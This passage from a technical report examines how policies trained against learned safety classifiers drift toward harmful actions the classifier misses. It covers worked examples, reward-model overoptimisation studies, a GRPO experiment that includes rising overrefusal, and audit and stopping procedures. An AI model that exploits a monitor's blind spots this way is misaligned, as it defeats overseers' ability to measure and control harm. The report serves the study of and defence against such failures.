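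Across the three random seeds used in both settings, the mean cost over the last ten training rounds was 29.4 without calibration and 23.7 with it, against a budget of 25. Cost was lower with calibration on two seeds, by 5.5 and 15.8, and higher on the third, by 4.3. A paired t-test gave p = 0.43, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The calibrated runs also used CLIP on every fourth image, while the uncalibrated runs used it on every image, so even a clear difference could not be attributed to calibration alone.

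Two sets of runs with identical calibrated settings, each using five seeds, had mean costs of 22.5 and 17.9. The difference, 4.7 before rounding, is nearly as large as the supposed effect of 5.7. If the true effect and its spread match those observed in the three seeds, an experiment would need about 27 matched pairs of seeds to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

The calibrated gate may even have worked against safety. In a separate check, its value tended to be higher during collisions than at other times, because it rises when an image matches the safe descriptions either unusually well or unusually poorly, and collision images matched them unusually poorly. Since the gate multiplies a bonus, the car would have received more of that bonus while hitting something. Lower cost was also a poor sign of safe driving in this task, because no policy completed even one stage of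 the course and policies that moved less generally collided less.

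## Training the policy and watching the classifier

A classifier can pass every calibration test and still underestimate the harm a policy does, because training changes which actions the classifier scores. Calibration is measured as an average over a particular set of actions. Training favours actions that earn high reward and score as safe, including some harmful actions that the classifier has misjudged. As the policy takes these misjudged actions more often, its true rate of harm rises, even though the classifier gives each action the same score as before.

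### How a policy finds the errors

Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 actions a score of 0.01 each, and 100 of them are harmful. The score is perfectly calibrated for a policy that picks among them uniformly at random. Each harmless action earns a reward of 1 and each harmful one earns 2. All the actions have the same measured cost, so no value of λ favours the harmless ones, and a policy that maximises reward will eventually take only harmful actions. Its average reward rises from 1.01 to 2 and its measured cost stays at 0.01, while the true rate of harm rises from 1 to 100 per cent.

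Even weak selection has a large effect. If an agent draws eight of these actions at random and takes the one with the highest reward, it causes harm 8 per cent of the time. That rises to 50 per cent with 69 draws and 95 per cent with 300.

Developers often restrain the policy with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far its action probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy multiplies each action's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In this example, the harmful share becomes

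$$\frac{0.01\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.01\,e^{1/\beta}+0.99},$$

which is 2.7 per cent at a β of 1, 60 per cent at 0.2 and 99.6 per cent at 0.1. A strong penalty prevents most of the damage, but it also limits what the policy can learn about earning reward safely.

The damage depends on the missed harmful actions getting more reward than the harmless ones. If every action got a reward of 1, training would not favor the harmful ones. But developers usually add a cost function because harmful actions get more reward in some situations, so the classifier will probably miss some high-reward harmful actions.

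### Overoptimised reward models

Researchers first measured this kind of selection in reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score. The small models' scores kept rising throughout training, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

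$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight. The score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), after which further training makes the policy worse.

Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes, two of which apply directly to safety classifiers. The first is random error. If a score is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in the score is real. Random error of this kind slows improvement but cannot make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second cause, which is that the policy moves outside the range of the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model gives them higher scores even where extra length no longer helps.

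The KL penalty offered little more protection than stopping early. At any given divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. The gold score also peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with six billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

How far a policy can usefully move depends on how many labels the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on the average gain in true reward:

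$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 1,000 relevant comparisons (pM = 1,000), the logarithm is 7.6, so increasing K beyond 7.6 does not raise the limit on the gain. Ten times as many comparisons increase the logarithm to 9.9, which raises the limit by only 14 per cent. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

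The limit applies to average reward and gives little protection against rare harms. In the example with 10,000 actions, a KL divergence of 0.14 is enough to raise the rate of harm from 1 to 10 per cent, and 4.6 to raise it to 100 per cent, both well below 7.6. A developer can use the KL divergence to decide when to check the policy, but can't treat a small value as evidence of safety.

### A safety judge as the reward

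*Jev-as-a-Reward* examined the same problem using Jev, a commercial model that outputs only a probability for a fixed yes-or-no question. The researchers used it to score whether a reply was harmful and, separately, whether the reply was a refusal. They treated a verdict as confident if its probability was at least 0.93, the lowest threshold at which confident verdicts were 95 per cent accurate on 100 labelled replies. A confident miss was therefore a harmful reply with a harm score of about 0.07 or less.

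Before any training, the researchers tested Jev on 1,609 replies with human labels, 267 of them harmful. It confidently missed 30 of the harmful replies, or 11.2 per cent, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Its ECE was 0.014. The 30 misses were less than 2 per cent of all replies, so they could have added at most 0.019 to the ECE, even if each had scored exactly 0.

A second classifier would have caught only about half of these misses. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of the same 30 replies and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have confidently missed about three. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut Jev's confident misses to 1.9 per cent of harmful replies, but it left 63 per cent of all replies below the threshold, and a slower judge would have to check those.

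The researchers then trained two policies, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used GRPO, which compares replies to the same prompt, and sampled eight replies per prompt. Each run had 300 steps with 32 prompts per step, and about 40 per cent of the prompts asked for something harmful. On those prompts, the basic reward was one minus the probability of harm. On the others, it was one minus the probability of refusal, so a policy that refused everything would score badly.

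Five variants each changed part of this design. The first gave a reward of 1 when Jev's harm score was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The second used gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to score uncertain replies to harmful prompts as 0 or 1, and the third used it to score every reply to a harmful prompt. The fourth added a helpfulness score for prompts that weren't harmful, and the fifth replaced Jev with WildGuard.

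Two further models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, acted as reference judges. They labelled replies for measurement and never affected the reward. The researchers used these labels to compute two quantities:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{harmful replies confidently passed}}{\text{all harmful replies}}, \qquad \text{amount} = \frac{\text{harmful replies confidently passed}}{\text{all replies to harmful prompts}}.$$

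In one Llama run with the basic reward, harmful replies fell from 103 per 1,000 in the first 50 steps to 30 per 1,000 in the second half of training. Those that Jev confidently passed fell by almost two-thirds, from about 15 to about 5 per 1,000, but their share of all harmful replies rose from 14 to 18 per cent. The researchers call this pattern "concentration", and they call a significant rise in the number of confidently passed harmful replies "escape". A developer who tracked only the share would have mistaken this improvement for a failure.

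### What training did to the missed harm

The table gives the results for Llama, with a semicolon separating the two random seeds. Passed harm is measured with Qwen3Guard, early and late in training. HarmBench contains 300 harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard contains 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The last column shows how often another model chose the trained policy's answers over the starting model's on ordinary instructions.

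| Reward on harmful prompts | Passed harm (%) | HarmBench attack success (%) | OR-Bench-Hard refusals (%) | Preferred to starting model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | – | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Jev's probability | 1.48 to 0.54; 1.74 to 1.30 | 4.0; 15.3 | 25.6; 15.7 | 22.7; 34.1 |
| Jev's 0/1 verdict | 2.41 to 3.93; 2.00 to 3.74 | 16.3; 16.7 | 9.0; 24.0 | 27.5; 33.9 |
| Jev's probability, uncertain cases to gpt-4o-mini | 1.58 to 2.59; 1.65 to 2.27 | 2.3; 9.7 | 49.7; 39.3 | 17.0; 26.2 |
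| gpt-4o-mini's 0/1 verdict | 1.67 to 2.71; 2.17 to 2.60 | 6.0; 7.7 | 29.7; 31.5 | 25.3; 33.1 |
| Jev's probability, with helpfulness on other prompts | 1.25 to 0.47; 1.43 to 0.47 | 1.7; 3.3 | 42.8; 22.9 | 59.4; 53.2 |
| WildGuard's probability | 0.27 to 0.21; 0.16 to 0.21 | 4.0; 6.3 | 59.1; 19.6 | 40.3; 45.2 |

The researchers trained 11 runs on Jev's probability, counting both policies, the helpfulness variant and three runs with different training settings. Passed harm, as measured by Qwen3Guard, fell in all 11 runs, and in seven the drop was statistically significant. Training on Jev's 0/1 verdict instead significantly raised passed harm in both seeds, by 1.5 and 1.7 points. HarmBench attack success still fell in those two runs, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have missed the increase.

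GRPO's update rule suggests an explanation. Suppose seven replies in a group are refusals with harm scores of 0.001 and the eighth is subtly harmful with a score of 0.06. Under the 0/1 reward, all eight earn 1 and the group provides no signal. With probabilities, the eighth earns slightly less, but because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it ends up about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, just as it would with a harm score of 1. Training on probabilities can therefore keep making replies less likely even when Jev already rates them as safe.

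The measured signal is consistent with this account. For Llama, 92 per cent of the groups for harmful prompts gave no signal under Jev's 0/1 verdicts, compared with 70 to 75 per cent under its probabilities. For Qwen, 40 per cent gave no signal under the probabilities. Groups with a signal had a wider spread of rewards under the 0/1 verdicts (0.41, compared with 0.06 under the probabilities), but dividing by the standard deviation removes most of that difference.

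In a later breakdown by topic, the rise under 0/1 verdicts was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, at 5.2 and 6.7 points. On all other prompts, the rise was 1.1 and 1.2 points. The change on the health prompts was not significant when measured with gpt-oss, the other reference judge. The 0/1 reward probably makes missed harm more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

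The two reference judges' results differed most for the runs with WildGuard. Passed harm barely changed under Qwen3Guard's labels but rose from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent and from 1.18 to 1.54 per cent under gpt-oss's. The first increase was significant, and most of the replies behind it began with a refusal and then complied. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such replies as unsafe, so a developer who monitored WildGuard with Qwen3Guard alone would have missed the increase.

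Some of the safety gains came with more refusals of harmless requests. With Jev's probability as the reward, the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Qwen fell from 24.0 per cent to 5.3 and 4.7 per cent, but Qwen's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 17.9 per cent to 47.8 and 76.9 per cent. Llama refused slightly less often than before, so its safety gain did not come from refusing everything doubtful, but its answers to ordinary instructions became shorter and worse. The helpfulness term corrected this for Llama, while Qwen's answers remained worse than its starting model's.

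Two seeds per condition are too few to rank rewards that perform similarly. Results also varied widely within runs. In one run trained on gpt-4o-mini's verdicts, HarmBench attack success fell from 73.0 per cent at step 100 to 1.7 per cent at step 200. The study used a single training algorithm and updated only a small set of added weights in each model, so larger policies or training all the weights may give different results.

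### What people found in the audit

Two people labelled 200 replies from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs trained on Jev's probability. The sample included 60 replies that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3 per cent of these 60 replies, and for 11.1 per cent of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe. Passed harm had been measured using Qwen3Guard's unsafe label, so the measurement was about nine times too high.

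This also weakens the finding about 0/1 rewards. The audit did not include those runs, but if people had rejected the same proportion of Qwen3Guard's flags there, the rise of 1.5 to 1.7 points would have been about 0.2 points. The human labels are also uncertain because the two annotators' agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They never both labelled the same confident miss as harmful.

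In the whole audit, Jev confidently passed ten replies whose final label was harmful. The judge used in training, gpt-4o-mini, caught none of them. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same one and missed the other nine. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that a stronger automatic judge can't fully replace human labels.

### From a reward to a budgeted cost

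*Jev-as-a-Reward* used the safety score as a reward, without a separate cost, a budget or a multiplier. On harmful prompts, the reward depended only on safety. A refusal with a harm score of 0.001 received a reward of 0.999, while a harmful reply that the classifier missed, with a score of 0.05, received 0.95, so the policy had a small incentive to refuse. Even the helpfulness variant gave no reward for helpful answers to harmful prompts.

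In a constrained problem, the same harmful reply might earn a helpfulness reward of 1 and the refusal 0. After the penalty, the harmful reply scores 1 − 0.05λ and the refusal −0.001λ, so training favors the harmful reply unless λ exceeds about 20. If the average measured cost is within budget, λ falls, and the incentive to avoid the harmful reply weakens further. The fall in passed harm across the 11 runs is therefore weak evidence about policies trained with a cost budget.

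The findings about Jev before training apply fully to a constrained policy, because they do not depend on how the policy uses the score. If trained with the same judge, it would start with the same 30 blind spots and the same reassuring ECE. The measurement method also applies, because a developer can record both the share and the amount of passed harm for any policy whose actions a person or a separate judge can label.

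### Advantages that could change sign

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a method that reduces the influence of unreliable scores during the policy step. Training reinforces a reply if its advantage, here its score minus the group's average, is positive and suppresses it if negative, so a scoring error does the most damage when it changes the sign. The method estimates how easily that could happen. The last layer of the reward model computes a weighted sum of features h, and the smallest change in its weights that would flip the sign for reply j is

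$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert},$$

where A_j is the advantage and h̄ is the average of the group's features. The method then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε sets how much error to allow for.

Suppose ε is 0.15. A reply with an advantage of 0.2 and features 1 unit from the average has a Δ of 0.2, so it keeps a quarter of its advantage. Another reply has an advantage of 0.6, but its features are 6 units from the average. Its Δ is 0.1 and its multiplier is −0.5, so training makes it less likely despite its larger advantage. Replies unlike the rest of their group therefore need a larger advantage before training reinforces them.

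On a summarisation task, the method raised a one-billion-parameter policy's win rate against human-written summaries, as scored by a larger judge, from 21.0 to 60.0 per cent. With a different policy of 1.5 billion parameters, it made no clear difference (66.0 per cent compared with 66.9). The researchers used the larger judge's scores to choose the settings for every method. A developer without such a judge would need human labels instead. When the KL penalty was very weak, the policy collapsed with or without the method.

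The experiments did not include a separate safety cost, but a developer could apply the same formula to a classifier's logits, which are also weighted sums of features. The formula would help with scores that are close to the group's average or depend on unusual features. But a confident miss can have a large Δ, and the formula would then barely change its score.

### What to log

At every update, the developer should record the average reward, the average cost, λ and the KL divergence from the starting policy. For each batch, the developer should also record the share of groups with equal costs and how often the policy refuses or does nothing on harmless tasks. Saving the logits and a random sample of the actions lets the developer investigate problems later.

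None of these numbers measures true harm, because the average cost and λ both come from the classifier. If a policy learns to write harmful replies that the classifier passes, λ falls, which also reduces the penalty on other harmful replies. Under the fixed penalty of Pandit and colleagues, λ never changes, so the developer can instead log the share of batches in which the penalty was active.

A second classifier can score the saved actions with little compute, and the WildGuard runs showed that two classifiers work better than one. The developer also needs human labels at regular intervals. Each audit can include 300 actions drawn at random from those with low scores, to measure the rate of missed harm, and another 100 chosen because they combine a low score with an unusually high reward. Those 100 are the most likely to contain errors that training has selected for, but they should not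 count towards the estimated rate because they are not a random sample. RLSF's rule of labelling unfamiliar runs could miss such errors.

Audits should start early, since a small divergence can make a rare harm many times more common. If a vendor updates the classifier, the developer should also repeat the original offline test. *Jev-as-a-Reward* rescored 4,324 labelled items with a new version of Jev for 14 cents and found 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old version.

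### When to relabel and refit

A developer can compare the harm found in the random sample with the harm that the scores imply. If the 300 low-scoring actions have an average score of 0.003, about one should be harmful. If the scores are accurate, the sample would contain four or more harmful actions about 1.3 per cent of the time, so four is a reasonable trigger for collecting more labels and refitting the classifier. Over ten audits, this rule would still raise at least one false alarm about one time in eight.

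Refitting has to include retraining the classifier, because correcting its scores cannot separate actions that have the same score. In the example with 10,000 actions, a Platt or isotonic correction fitted to labels from the trained policy would raise the scores of the 9,900 harmless actions to nearly 1, along with those of the harmful ones. After retraining the classifier, the developer recalibrates it on a fresh random sample of actions, because harmful actions are more common among the 100 targeted labels than in the policy's usual behavior.

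Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the reward model repeatedly. In each of four rounds, they used a larger model to label preferences between the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy again. Training each reward model on the pooled preferences from all rounds so far gave much better results than the alternatives. The gap between learned and true reward shrank over the rounds but did not disappear, and most methods gained little after the third round.

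Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns of this kind. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, their formula gives an extra gold score of βd log k. Going from one round to four adds 1.39βd, and going from four to eight adds half as much. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. It also implies that refitting does not recover the reward lost to random errors in the scores.

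After refitting the classifier, the developer must choose where to restart the policy. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original policy in each round was robust, while policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. For a constrained policy, λ should also be reset, because its old value reflects the old scores. Dai and colleagues also worked in rounds, labelling new replies from the model in training before each retraining of the cost model.

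### When to stop

The developer cannot tell from the training log when to stop, because the log does not measure true harm. The developer should save regular checkpoints and audit each one by labeling a random sample of all its actions. The best candidate is the checkpoint with the highest reward among those whose true harm is within budget.

The sample has to be large enough to show that the harm rate is within budget. With the delivery robot's budget of 0.06 harms per trip, 15 harmful trips in 400 give an estimated rate of 3.75 per cent and a 95 per cent upper limit just under 6 per cent, so the checkpoint passes. With 20 harmful trips, the estimate would still be within budget at 5 per cent, but the upper limit would be well above 6 per cent, so the checkpoint would fail. A developer who picks the best of many checkpoints should label a fresh sample from that checkpoint, since it may have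 passed by luck.

Training should pause as soon as an audit triggers a refit, because further updates would reinforce the same errors. It should stop for good if several rounds of refitting no longer reduce the gap between measured and audited harm. The developer can then return to the last checkpoint that passed, restrict the actions the policy may take, or keep a person in charge of the cases the classifier misjudges.

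### Matching symptoms to causes

The same symptom can have several causes, some of which call for opposite corrections. If λ keeps rising, for example, the policy may be dangerous, or the classifier may be assigning cost to harmless actions. Labeling a small sample usually shows which is true.

| Symptom | Possible causes | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ climbs without limit | Label smoothing or a balanced training set has inflated the scores of harmless actions; the budget is below what any useful policy can achieve; the policy is still causing harm | Score actions that people have labelled harmless, multiply the average by the length of a run and compare the result with d |
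| Measured cost falls but audited harm does not | The policy has moved towards harm that the classifier misses | Label low-scoring actions with unusually high rewards; retrain the classifier if many are harmful |
| The policy refuses everything or stays still | All useful actions have high scores; λ is still high after an earlier error; the reward for harmless help is too small | Compare scores for harmless help and for refusals; restart from an earlier checkpoint with a lower λ |
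| λ stays near zero while reward keeps rising | The task is safe at this budget, or the scores are too low | Label a random sample of recent actions and compare the rate of harm with the average score |
| Most groups have equal costs | The replies are identical; the scores are saturated or rounded; the cost is a 0/1 verdict | Count duplicate replies and compare the saved logits |
| Two reference judges disagree about missed harm | One of them shares the classifier's blind spot, or the other raises false alarms | Have people label the replies on which they disagree |
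| Measured cost jumps between two updates | The classifier or its correction has changed; the mix of tasks has changed | Rescore a fixed set of labelled actions with the current classifier |
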